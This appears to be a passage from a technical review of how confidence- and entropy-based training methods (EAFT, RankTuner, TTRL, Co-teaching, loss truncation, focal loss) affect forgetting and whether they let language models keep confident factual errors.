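On Qwen3-4B, general ability fell by 4.6 points under NLL and by 1.0 under EAFT, with nearly equal mathematics scores. Most of the drop under NLL came from the pronoun test, which fell by 10.7 points, while MMLU fell by only 0.6. The 32-billion-parameter model had the most mathematics to learn, and it gained 22.7 points under NLL and 21.7 under EAFT. Most of what these solutions teach therefore seems to lie at positions where the model is unsure. Gains under DFT were much smaller, probably because it also discounts unlikely targets at those positions.

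Small differences in the mathematics column mean little, because two of its three tests have only 30 questions each. Diao and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report by its average score on these same benchmarks.

In the other two experiments, the models gained about one point or less on the target task, so neither experiment shows whether EAFT can correct facts that a model has wrong. After training on medical data, a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B rose from 72.6 to 73.6 on medical questions with NLL and to 73.7 with EAFT, while its general ability score fell from 86.1 to 81.3 with NLL and to 84.5 with EAFT. On a test of using software tools, Qwen3-4B rose from 60.5 to 61.4 with NLL and to 60.8 with EAFT, while its general ability score fell from 81.1 to 74.8 with NLL and to 77.5 with EAFT.

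### What the suppressed tokens contain

Diao and colleagues found that the confident conflicts in their data were mostly specific names (such as "Jayden"), rare technical terms and noise. Some of these tokens are arbitrary, and learning them doesn't help the model, but others express uncommon facts, like "Canberra".

One experiment suggests that confident positions matter for learning. Dropping the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy prevented forgetting, but Qwen3-4B scored only 65.60 in mathematics, compared with 69.27 with EAFT. Diao and colleagues conclude that confident conflicts carry signals the model needs. The evidence for this is indirect, because the mask also drops every token that the model predicts confidently and correctly. The score was also lower than the 68.3 the model had before fine-tuning. Withholding useful lessons would not explain that drop, so the mask probably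 did some other damage too.

In the training curves, the loss on low-entropy tokens fell toward zero under NLL but stayed roughly flat under EAFT. Diao and colleagues interpret this as protection of existing knowledge. But if the token is a correction, such as "Canberra" where the model answers "Sydney", a flat loss means that the model still gives the wrong answer.

The EAFT paper lists this among its limitations. EAFT doesn't suit training meant to override a belief, such as correcting outdated facts, because it treats the new fact as a conflict and suppresses it. It also protects whatever a model is confidently wrong about. Elsewhere, though, the paper presents it as an advantage that EAFT lowers the weight on a token if the model becomes overconfident about a hallucination during training. That would make the hallucination harder to correct, since the reduced weight applies to the label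 that contradicts it.

### Giving confident mistakes more weight

Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, start from the opposite view. Where the model is nearly certain, there is usually one right continuation, so a mistake there is critical and should get more weight. Their method, RankTuner, compares the target's rank among the model's predictions with the average rank that the model's own probabilities imply. "Canberra" ranks second, while the expected rank is 1.01, so the model did worse than it expected to. The working formula is

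$$w = (p\,s)^{-K}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{[\log_2(\xi+1)]^2}$$

where $s$ is an estimate of the expected rank and $\xi$ is the larger of $s$ and the actual rank. This gives "Canberra" a weight of 6.2. A direct comparison of the ranks would give only about 1.3, but the formula replaces the rank of 2 with its upper limit, $1/p$, which is 100.

For mathematics, Yu and colleagues also multiply the weight by $p$, arguing that the model already knows most of the material and that unlikely targets are often noise. "Canberra" then gets a weight of 0.062. So even this method gives little weight to corrections of confident errors in subjects that the model mostly knows.

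Wang and colleagues propose DEFT in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*. Like EAFT, this loss protects the model's confident predictions. Its gate is $p^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, so it behaves like DFT when the model is confident and like NLL when it is unsure.

| Loss | Weight on "Canberra" at 0.01 | Weight on one of 20 equally likely tokens | Time for "Canberra" from 0.01 to 0.5 |
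|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1 | 1 | 5.6 |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.05 | 108 |
| DEFT | 0.011 | 0.86 | 88 |
| EAFT | 0.019 | 1 | 77 |
| RankTuner, mathematics | 0.062 | about 0.05 | 29 |
| RankTuner, other data | 6.2 | about 1.1 | 2.7 |

Wrong labels get the extra weight too. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the general version of RankTuner settles at a probability of about 0.83 for the right answer, compared with 0.9 under NLL. Yu and colleagues tested their signal on noise by inserting an irrelevant sentence into a tenth of their examples. The 10% of tokens that the RankTuner signal ranked highest included 26% of the inserted tokens, compared with 40% for low probability alone and 55% for entropy alone. But an irrelevant sentence is easier to discount than a plausible false answer. If a model was sure of "Canberra", a label of "Sydney" would get the full weight of 6.2.

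In mathematics, RankTuner averaged 40.7% per attempt over five benchmarks on Qwen3-8B, compared with 38.6% for DFT. With 16 attempts, it reached 66.3%, compared with 56.7% for DFT. EAFT averaged only 26.2% per attempt, close to NLL's 25.1%. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retested EAFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 22.7% for EAFT, 21.9% for NLL and 37.5% for DFT.

Both groups found DFT far ahead of EAFT in mathematics, the reverse of what Diao and colleagues found. Sampling may be part of the reason. Yu and colleagues drew answers at temperature 1, which favours a model with concentrated probabilities, and in their tests DFT lowered entropy sharply while EAFT raised it slightly. The data and the starting models also differed. In the tests by Li and colleagues, plain fine-tuning raised the average score on general benchmarks in all three models, so there was little forgetting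 for EAFT to prevent.

### Sharpening a finished update

SCALE, from the same paper by Li and colleagues, acts after plain fine-tuning, by training gates on the finished update to minimise entropy. A two-answer model shows when this helps. Let $m$ be the right answer's lead and $p$ its probability, and suppose that one part of the update adds $a$ to the lead when its gate $\lambda$ is 1. Then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \lambda} = -m\,p(1-p)\,a$$

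Lowering the entropy $H$ therefore strengthens the helpful parts of the update only while $m$ is positive. At a tie there is no signal.

The gates can undo a partial correction if the right answer still trails after fine-tuning. "Canberra" starts 4.6 behind "Sydney". If fine-tuning raises "Canberra" by 6 relative to "Sydney", it leads by 1.4 and the gate will enlarge the gain. If fine-tuning raises it by only 3, its probability increases from 0.01 to 0.17, but it still trails. The gate then shrinks the gain, possibly to below zero, which would leave "Canberra" less likely than before fine-tuning. In practice, the gates share their parameters across many tokens, so no single question determines their values.

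Such reversals mostly helped in mathematics. When Li and colleagues stopped the gates from going negative, average scores fell by 17.0 points in one model and 9.2 in another. The main results use whichever of 42 gate ranges scored best on the reported benchmarks, but with one fixed range, a model averaged 37.8% over three training runs, compared with 32.3% for DFT.

On OpenBookQA, the science test, SCALE scored 0.6 to 4.6 points below plain fine-tuning in all three models. The plainly fine-tuned models got only 34% to 37% of the questions right, so their leading answer was usually wrong. The analysis predicts harm in that situation, although Li and colleagues didn't check whether this caused the lower scores.

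### What forgetting costs

Fine-tuning can cause enough forgetting to justify caution. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a larger model's correct answers to general-knowledge questions. Accuracy on such questions rose by 11.1 points but fell by an average of 38.5 points on other tasks, including safety tests. With GRPO, the model gained 14.6 points on the questions and lost nothing on the other tasks. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average loss on other tasks was 14.6 points with supervised fine-tuning and 0.2 with GRPO.

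They attribute the difference to on-policy data. Models trained using GRPO without its usual KL penalty forgot about as little as those trained with it in nearly every case, and so did models trained using a simpler algorithm that doesn't compute advantages.

They also fine-tuned models on correct answers that the models themselves had written before training. This data should contain few confident conflicts, yet it still caused severe forgetting. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the target task. These results are some evidence against the theory that confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting, and conflicts may be one cause among several. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) demonstrates another cause in a simple classifier, where correct labels cause forgetting if they also teach a style specific to the new task.

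In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose a more general explanation of forgetting. They found that it grows with the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. They argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it finds a solution close to the original model.

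In the classifier experiment, the model had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the model's existing predictions, the model forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. So supervised training can preserve old abilities without a likelihood gate, if the labels are close to what the model already predicts.

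This works because the task has many right answers. A sentence about Australia's capital can take many forms, but they all have to name the same city. Raising the probability of "Canberra" from 0.01 to 0.99 produces a KL divergence of 4.5 at that token with any method. A gate can avoid this divergence only by leaving the error at least partly in place. Keeping the rest of the sentence in the model's own words reduces the divergence at the other tokens without blocking the correction.

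Chen and colleagues tried something similar. At the start of each pass through the prompts, they had the model write new answers, then trained it on the correct ones. This method matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the target task, with little or no forgetting. But it still can't use a prompt that the model never answers correctly. Replacing only the wrong word in the model's own answer might avoid this, but they didn't test it.

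KL divergence did not always track forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each comparison included only six trained models.

Replay, which mixes older material into the new training data, is another way to limit forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a simplified model that fine-tuning keeps a share of the old behaviour equal to the share of old samples in the data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined replay with a weak KL penalty. With this method, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned the new task as well as they did with standard fine-tuning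 and forgot less than a seventh as much on average.

That penalty had a weight of 0.001. A strong penalty can itself block corrections. In the two-answer model with every label right, the probability of "Canberra" would settle at 0.45 or 0.67, depending on the direction of the KL divergence, if the weight were 0.5, which Diao and colleagues used for comparison. With a weight of 0.001, it passes 0.99 in either direction. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) also argues that a penalty on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

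### Whether tests of retained ability can find retained errors

Chen and colleagues define forgetting as accuracy before training minus accuracy after it. A question that the model gets wrong both times adds nothing, and a model that learned nothing would have a perfect score of zero.

Corrections and new errors also cancel out in this measure. Qwen3-4B's MMLU accuracy fell from 77.1% to 76.5% after NLL training. On 1,000 questions, that would be a drop from 771 correct answers to 765. The model could have lost 6 right answers and corrected nothing, or lost 46 and corrected 40. A model that stayed at 771 would look better on this measure, even if it kept all 229 of its errors. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* include TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. An unchanged score there can mean that the model still gives the same false answers.

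Scores on the new task are also a poor measure of how many confident errors remain, because isolated errors are usually too few to affect an average much. A direct test would train the model on correct answers to questions it confidently gets wrong, then count the remaining errors. It would also include false labels for questions the model confidently gets right, to measure how much protection the loss provides. The EAFT and SCALE experiments don't include such a test, so they can show that a model kept its abilities but not how many of its mistakes it kept.

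## Self-training on confident predictions

In the methods so far, the gate sets how much a label counts, but the label comes from a person, a grader or another model. In self-training, the model also supplies the labels, which are called pseudo-labels. Developers have the model label new data, keep the labels it is confident in, train it on them and repeat. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99, "Sydney" becomes the label and passes any ordinary confidence test, and training on it then reinforces that answer.

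On its own, this changes little, because the push on "Sydney" is only 0.01. In the two-answer model, "Canberra" takes about 100 units to fall from 0.01 to 0.005. The pseudo-labels do more harm by competing with true labels. Suppose a share $s$ of the training on this question uses the true label and the rest uses the pseudo-label "Sydney". As long as "Sydney" remains the pseudo-label, the probability of "Canberra" settles at $s$, as it would with any mix of right and wrong labels under NLL. Without a confidence threshold, true labels have to make up more than half of the training to correct the error. With a threshold of 0.95, any share above 5% is enough, because the pseudo-label is dropped once the probability of "Sydney" falls below 0.95. If the share is 3%, the probability of "Canberra" never rises above 0.03.

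### Confirmation bias

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones (*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, 2019). They called it confirmation bias when a network overfits to its own wrong pseudo-labels.

They illustrate it with "two moons", a set of 1,000 points in two interlocking but visibly separate crescents, with only four labelled points per crescent. A small network trained on its own pseudo-labels learned a straight boundary that cut through both crescents, and further training didn't bend the boundary to fit them.

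Their remedies were mixup and a minimum number of truly labelled examples per batch. Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. The network then has less reason to become certain of any single pseudo-label, so its mistakes are easier to overturn. The minimum matters because true labels can be very scarce. With 500 labelled images in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, a batch of 100 contains about one. These are the error rates on held-out images:

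| Training | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Training on the true labels alone gave error rates on a separate test set of about 44% with 500 labels and 19% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore seems to have hurt the network with 500 labels and helped the one with 4,000. Arazo and colleagues also measured how certain the network was when it was wrong. This certainty rose sharply during plain pseudo-labelling, and both remedies reduced it.

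Using both remedies wasn't always enough. With 500 labels and a different network design, the error was still 29.5% because the network fitted wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the true ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and more varied image distortions reduced the error to 10.9%.

### What confidence thresholds throw away

Later methods mostly try to reduce confirmation bias by discarding low-confidence pseudo-labels. FixMatch uses one fixed threshold, often 0.95, so it discards the most pseudo-labels from classes that are hard for the model. FlexMatch gives each class its own threshold and lowers it for classes the model is learning slowly. FreeMatch also adjusts its thresholds to the model's confidence during training, so it discards fewer pseudo-labels early on. All three methods keep a wrong label if the model gives it 0.99 confidence,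 and they may discard a correct label with 0.6.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, examined the images that FixMatch rejects. For each image in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they divided its distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the nearest other class. The ratio averaged 0.57 for accepted images and 1.01 for rejected ones. So the rejected images were, on average, near the boundary between two classes, where a classifier needs examples to place that boundary.

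Jiang and colleagues' add-on trains a small extra network to relabel rejected images and choose which ones to put back. It lowered the error in all 30 combinations of method and data set, by 1.49 percentage points on average, although many of the individual gains were smaller than the spread across three runs. Putting the chosen images back with their original pseudo-labels gave a higher error than leaving out all the rejected images. The threshold had correctly excluded these labels, but discarding the images with them wasted information. The add-on doesn't change accepted labels and uses them to check its corrections, so it can't fix a wrong label that the model was confident in, and it may learn from that label.

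A threshold can also distort conclusions drawn from the labels. Suppose half of a population has a 0.6 probability of belonging to a group, the other half has a 0.4 probability, and these probabilities are accurate. A threshold of 0.5 labels the first half as members and the second half as non-members. If membership raises income by 1 unit, average income in the two halves differs by only 0.2, so a regression on the labels gives a fifth of the true effect.

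Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, derived the general formula. A regression on thresholded labels finds the true effect multiplied by

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_{\text{hard}}\,a_{\text{soft}}]}{\mathbb{E}[a_{\text{hard}}^2]}$$

where $a_{\text{hard}}$ is the thresholded label and $a_{\text{soft}}$ the original probability, each after subtracting what the regression's control variables predict. In a simulation with a true effect of 1, the labels gave 0.25 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.15 with a threshold of 0.9, while an estimate from the probabilities gave about 1.

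Discarding uncertain cases, as FixMatch does, removed some of this bias but left little data. At a threshold of 0.95, only 57 of 3,000 cases remained on average, and the mean squared error was 456 times that of the probability-based estimate. On real census data, where the classifier was accurate, thresholded labels recovered about 92% of the effect and did better than the probabilities. Kurbucz studied a single round of labelling, so these figures exclude any feedback from retraining.

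### STaR and the supplied answer

Language models can also train on their own reasoning. *STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) starts from questions with known answers but no worked solutions. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the trainer keeps only the reasoning that reaches the right answer. The model then trains on both the reasoning and the answer with plain NLL, as *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes. Because the filter checks against the true answer, the model doesn't train on its own wrong answer, "Sydney". But it can train on "Canberra" only when it happens to produce that answer, about once in a hundred tries.

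STaR removes most of this obstacle with a step called rationalization. When the model fails a question, the trainer gives it the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. The trainer then adds the reasoning and answer to the fine-tuning data, so NLL pushes "Canberra" up with nearly full strength. The model still has to produce the reasoning itself, so it must be able to find some route to the answer.

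That route may be a bad one, because *STaR* reports many poor rationales on questions with a high chance of a lucky guess, such as yes/no questions. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of yes/no questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 60% right, and two thirds of the reasoning that passes the filter comes from lucky guesses. If a guess succeeds only 1% of the time, that share falls to about 4%. The first round also needs a model that does better than chance, and GPT-2 couldn't get started even on arithmetic. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that this kind of training often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right, which would also weaken any later filter based on confidence.

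### Rewards from a majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model without known correct answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times and used the most common answer as the label. They then trained the model with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 to answers that matched this label and 0 to the rest. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 46.7% to 83.4% and Llama 3.1 8B from 48.6% to 63.7%. The Qwen result should be read with some caution because random rewards also raised that model's score by about 21 points.

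With only two possible answers, everything depends on which one the model gives more often. Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer. This is how often the majority of an odd number of samples is right:

| Samples | Right majority if $p = 0.4$ | Right majority if $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 63 | about 5% | about 95% |

More samples help the model that starts at 0.6 and hurt the one that starts at 0.4. With a large group of samples, the lead of the right answer changes at speed $p(1-p)$, rising if $p$ is above one half and falling if it is below. The first model climbs from 0.6 to 0.9 in about 12 units of time, and the second falls from 0.4 to 0.1 in the same time. With true rewards, the second model would reach 0.9 in about 15 units. Small groups sometimes produce a right majority at 0.4, but the average update still favors the wrong answer.

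Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version for questions with two possible answers. They split the vote's error into a part due to sampling luck, which shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, and a part due to the model's usual answer being wrong, which more samples don't reduce.

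In the "Canberra" case, about 85% of groups of 16 contain only "Sydney" and so provide no training signal. When a single "Canberra" appears, the majority vote gives it an advantage of −3.9 under GRPO, whereas an accurate grader would give it 3.9. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote discards every minority answer, whatever its quality.

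A penalty for moving away from a reference model can limit the damage. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that if the reference stays fixed, a wrong majority lowers the right answer's probability only once, however many times the optimisation is repeated. With a penalty weight of 1, the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.20 and stays there. If trainers instead reset the reference to the latest model after each round, the probability falls to 0.20, then 0.08, then 0.03.

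### Where gains turn into losses

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the samples. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, that answer will usually win when no single wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, but it will usually lose when one wrong answer appears 40% of the time. A model's average accuracy therefore doesn't determine the point where self-training starts to do harm.

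The tests by Wang and colleagues bear this out. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 6.9% to 16.7% on AIME 2024, but lowered it from 53.6% to 46.0% on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Wrong answers have fewer places to scatter when the model has to pick from a short list. On that test, the five models they trained divided by starting accuracy:

| Model | Before training | After TTRL |
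|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 76.1% |

The change from loss to gain at about 54% is suggestive, but it is based on five models that also differ in size and training. It is also not a hard limit, since a method by Wang and colleagues improved all five models on this test. The method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close and replays earlier unanimous answers.

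This caution makes sense because agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the winning answer's chance of being correct fell almost linearly with its share of the votes. But an error that the model repeats every time gets full agreement, so a gate based on agreement is least likely to filter it out.

Other methods reward confidence directly instead of taking a vote. If the reward is the probability of the answer itself, "Sydney" gets 0.99 and "Canberra" gets 0.01. In the two-answer model, the speed is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, so the turning point is again one half. Rewards for low entropy were more fragile than votes in tests by Wang and colleagues. RENT, which rewards low entropy, collapsed in 11 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while TTRL, which uses votes, collapsed in 3.

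Training for longer can also turn a gain into a loss. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics problems. When the reward came from majority votes, the model at first kept pace with one trained on true answers, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The most stable settings they found only postponed the collapse to around step 1,000. The way answers got worse depended on the reward. Rewarding an answer's total probability made answers too short, since each extra token lowers that probability, while rewarding low entropy made them repetitive.

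Collapse can also spread between questions. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), models trained on more than a critical number of problems at once ended up giving the same answer to every problem, and their accuracy fell to chance. Models that started out confident enough never collapsed, but they also kept their original answer to every problem, so any confident errors would have remained.

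*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a similar collapse on 64 multiple-choice questions. The model's most likely answer was the same letter for every question, and its accuracy was 12%. This was a lock-in, because reversing the collapse took more exploration than preventing it would have.

### When self-training corrects errors

Self-training can correct some of a model's wrong majority answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial majority vote was right on 66.4% of MATH-500, and after TTRL the model averaged 83.4%. If training had only strengthened each question's initial majority, the model could not have scored above 66.4%.

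Zuo and colleagues explain this partly by "lucky hits". On AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the wrong label either, and they correctly received 0. But when the label is wrong, only wrong answers can earn a reward. The 92% is also less impressive given that the model got only about 13% of its answers right, since a grader that gave every answer 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing.

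*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation. Each update combines hundreds of questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest comes from the other questions through shared parameters. Wrong majority labels pushed the model in unrelated directions, so their effects largely cancelled, while true answers pushed in a common direction. In the first batch for one model, the combined update favoured the right answer on 82% of the 76 questions where the majority was wrong.

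They then trained this 4-billion-parameter model for 20 steps and tested it on hard problems outside the training set. The majority answer was wrong on 66 problems before training. It was right on 13 of these afterward, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that were right at the start were no longer right after training. Training on true labels still worked better, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on all of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority labels. The run was also too short to reach the kind of late collapse that He and colleagues saw.

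A model trained on a single question doesn't get this help from other questions. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy-based reward, it became more certain of its initial answer in 22 cases, whether that answer was right or wrong. In only 3 cases did its answer change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Even so, training on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, again one at a time, corrected the model's answers to two problems it hadn't trained on.

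Self-training therefore corrects errors when mistakes are scattered and right answers agree, both among the samples for one question and across the questions in a batch. Wilson and colleagues tested the second condition by corrupting true rewards. Flipping 20% of them at random did not change the direction of the average update. When they instead flipped 20% by a rule that penalised the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, the update's cosine similarity with the true update fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction). When they flipped 31% this way, the similarity was −0.13, which means the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

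"Sydney" could be either kind of mistake. If it is an isolated slip, training on other capitals may help correct it. But suppose the model follows a rule that the largest city is the capital, and also answers "Istanbul" for Turkey, "Toronto" for Canada and "São Paulo" for Brazil. Those pseudo-labels all reinforce the same rule, and adding more countries whose largest city is not the capital to the batch strengthens the error.

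## Choosing examples and preference pairs by the model's own scores

Even when the labels come from outside the model, developers can use the model's scores to choose which examples it trains on. The usual score is the loss, which for classifiers and language models is normally the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Keeping the examples with the smallest loss therefore means keeping those the model already finds most probable.

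### Small-loss selection

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) used this rule in *Co-teaching* to train image classifiers on data in which up to half of the labels were wrong. They trained two networks from different random starting points. In each batch, each network picked the images with the smallest loss, and the other network trained on those images. The share of images dropped started near zero and rose over ten passes through the data until it equaled the share of wrong labels, which the researchers assumed they knew.

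The method relies on the order in which an untrained network learns. In the first passes it picks up patterns that many images share. Right labels follow those patterns and wrong labels mostly don't, so the wrong labels keep a high loss for a while. Later the network memorises them as well, and their loss no longer gives them away. Swapping the selections helps because two networks make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out errors that the other would have reinforced. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, the set of small photos in ten classes:

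| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | One network selecting for itself (MentorNet) | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, always the same wrong class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

A pretrained language model gives "Canberra" a loss of 4.6 and "Sydney" a loss of 0.01 before it has seen any labels, so its early losses reflect its old errors as well as errors in the data. *Co-teaching* requires a classifier that is already reliable enough for small losses to indicate clean labels. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) also stresses this requirement, and it trains both networks normally until they converge before selecting examples. Training with NLL first and gating later follows the same two-stage approach.

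The rule also removes correctly labeled examples that are rare or difficult. Suppose 20% of the examples have wrong labels, another 5% are unusual but correctly labeled, and the network gives both groups equally high losses. Dropping the 20% of examples with the highest losses then removes four fifths of each group. The selection looks successful because 95% of the remaining labels are right, but only a fifth of the unusual examples are left.

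Something like this may have happened when Han and colleagues varied the share of images they dropped from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 45% wrong labels, dropping 56% of the images gave an accuracy of 97.9%, but dropping 67.5% gave only 69.5%. With 50% wrong labels, dropping 75% gave 79.4%. The two low scores are about what a network would get if it recognised seven and eight of the ten digits, respectively, almost perfectly and never predicted the others. Han and colleagues suggest the cause was too little training data, and they don't report accuracy by digit. But a small-loss rule could well eliminate whole digits, because images of a digit that the network rarely predicts have a high loss, so the rule drops them and the network predicts that digit even less.

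### Loss truncation in text generation

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) applied a similar rule to a model that writes news headlines. They checked 300 headlines from the Gigaword data set by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article, such as the day of the week. A model trained on these headlines learns to invent such details. The headlines with added facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, and made up over 80% of those with a loss above 40.

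Their method first trains on all the data with the standard negative log-likelihood loss. It then estimates the distribution of losses from the last 10,000 examples and skips any example whose loss is above a chosen cut-off. On Gigaword, they dropped the 60% of examples with the highest loss. If only 35% of headlines contain facts that aren't in the article, at least 25 of every 60 dropped headlines did not have this fault.

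The quality of the model's headlines rose from 0.58 to 0.70 on a scale based on human ratings, while their diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88. When the researchers also kept only the most probable tenth of the model's outputs, raters scored these headlines as more faithful to the articles than the human-written ones (3.79 versus 3.63), but diversity fell to 0.12.

Loss worked as a signal here because the invented facts were hard to predict. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found that the method is less effective at reducing invented names when false sentences don't have a higher loss than true ones. An error that the model shares with its training data has a low loss and passes the filter, which can remove a sentence that contradicts the error because its loss is high. Truncating the loss on single tokens and cleaning the data for unsupported names both reduced the number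 of invented names.

### Using a robust loss to make a network more biased

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that favouring easy examples can entrench an error, which the researchers did deliberately. They coloured the MNIST digits so that each digit nearly always appeared in its own colour. A network can then score well in training by recognising the colour and ignoring the shape. When 99% of the 60,000 training images follow this pattern, about 600 contradict it. All the labels are right, so these 600 images are genuine corrections to the rule that colour identifies the digit.

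They trained one network with generalized cross-entropy, a loss from research on noisy labels:

$$\frac{1 - p^{0.7}}{0.7}$$

This is the loss $f_\alpha$ with $\alpha = 0.7$, so the gate is $p^{0.7}$, and a target with probability 0.01 gets 4% of the NLL push. The gated network and one trained with plain NLL both reached 100% on images that followed the colour pattern. On images that broke the pattern, the NLL network got about half right, while the gated network was close to random guessing. The NLL network had learned part of the real task, and the gate prevented the other network from doing so.

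In the two-answer model, a loss with $\alpha$ below 1 only delays corrections, but the delay can be long. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the probability of a right answer takes about 900 units to rise from 0.0001 to one half, compared with 10 under NLL. So the result could reflect a delay too severe to overcome in 100 passes through the data. Shared parameters probably made the delay worse, because training on the other 99% of the images kept reinforcing the network's use of colour.

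Nam and colleagues then used the biased network as a detector. A second network trains on the same images at the same time, with each image's NLL multiplied by

$$W = \frac{L_B}{L_B + L_D}$$

where $L_B$ is the biased network's loss on the image and $L_D$ the second network's own. Images that only the biased network gets wrong have a weight near 1. The table shows accuracy on test images that break the pattern, after training in which 99% of images followed it. In the corrupted sets, each kind of object in CIFAR-10 usually appears with its own type of image distortion.

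| Data | Plain NLL | Detector trained with plain NLL | Detector trained with generalized cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 44.8% | 44.4% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set | 14.2% | 17.2% | 39.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second set | 12.1% | 14.9% | 40.8% |

A detector trained with plain NLL barely helped, so the method depends on the gate making the first network worse. The method also worked on photographs of faces, where gender was correlated with hair colour, and raised accuracy on the exceptions from 52.5% to 81.2%.

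The bias did harm only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the real task. When Nam and colleagues made colour the target and the digit the misleading hint, plain training scored 99.97%. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) used the same loss to capture a bias in X-rays, whose source hinted at the diagnosis. The paper notes that the loss was designed to fit easy, clean examples first and memorise hard, noisy ones slowly. Exceptions to a shortcut are also hard examples, so the loss delays learning them too.

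In a language model, the rule that the largest city is the capital could be such a shortcut. It works for most countries, so a gate that favours easy targets would strengthen it and suppress the exceptions.

### Giving errors more weight

Several older methods do the opposite and emphasise what the model gets wrong. Boosting trains a series of simple classifiers and raises the weight of an example each time the current one misclassifies it. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model, collects the training examples it gets wrong and trains a second model that counts those examples many times over. Focal loss, which *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) uses against shortcuts, multiplies the NLL by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is usually 2. At that setting the gate on the NLL push is

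$$(1-p)^2 - 2p(1-p)\ln p$$

With a focusing parameter of 2, the focal-loss gradient is 1.07 times the cross-entropy gradient for "Canberra" at a probability of 0.01, and 0.0003 times for "Sydney" at 0.99. Focal loss therefore leaves the correction with about its full weight and removes nearly all the weight from answers the model already considers highly probable.

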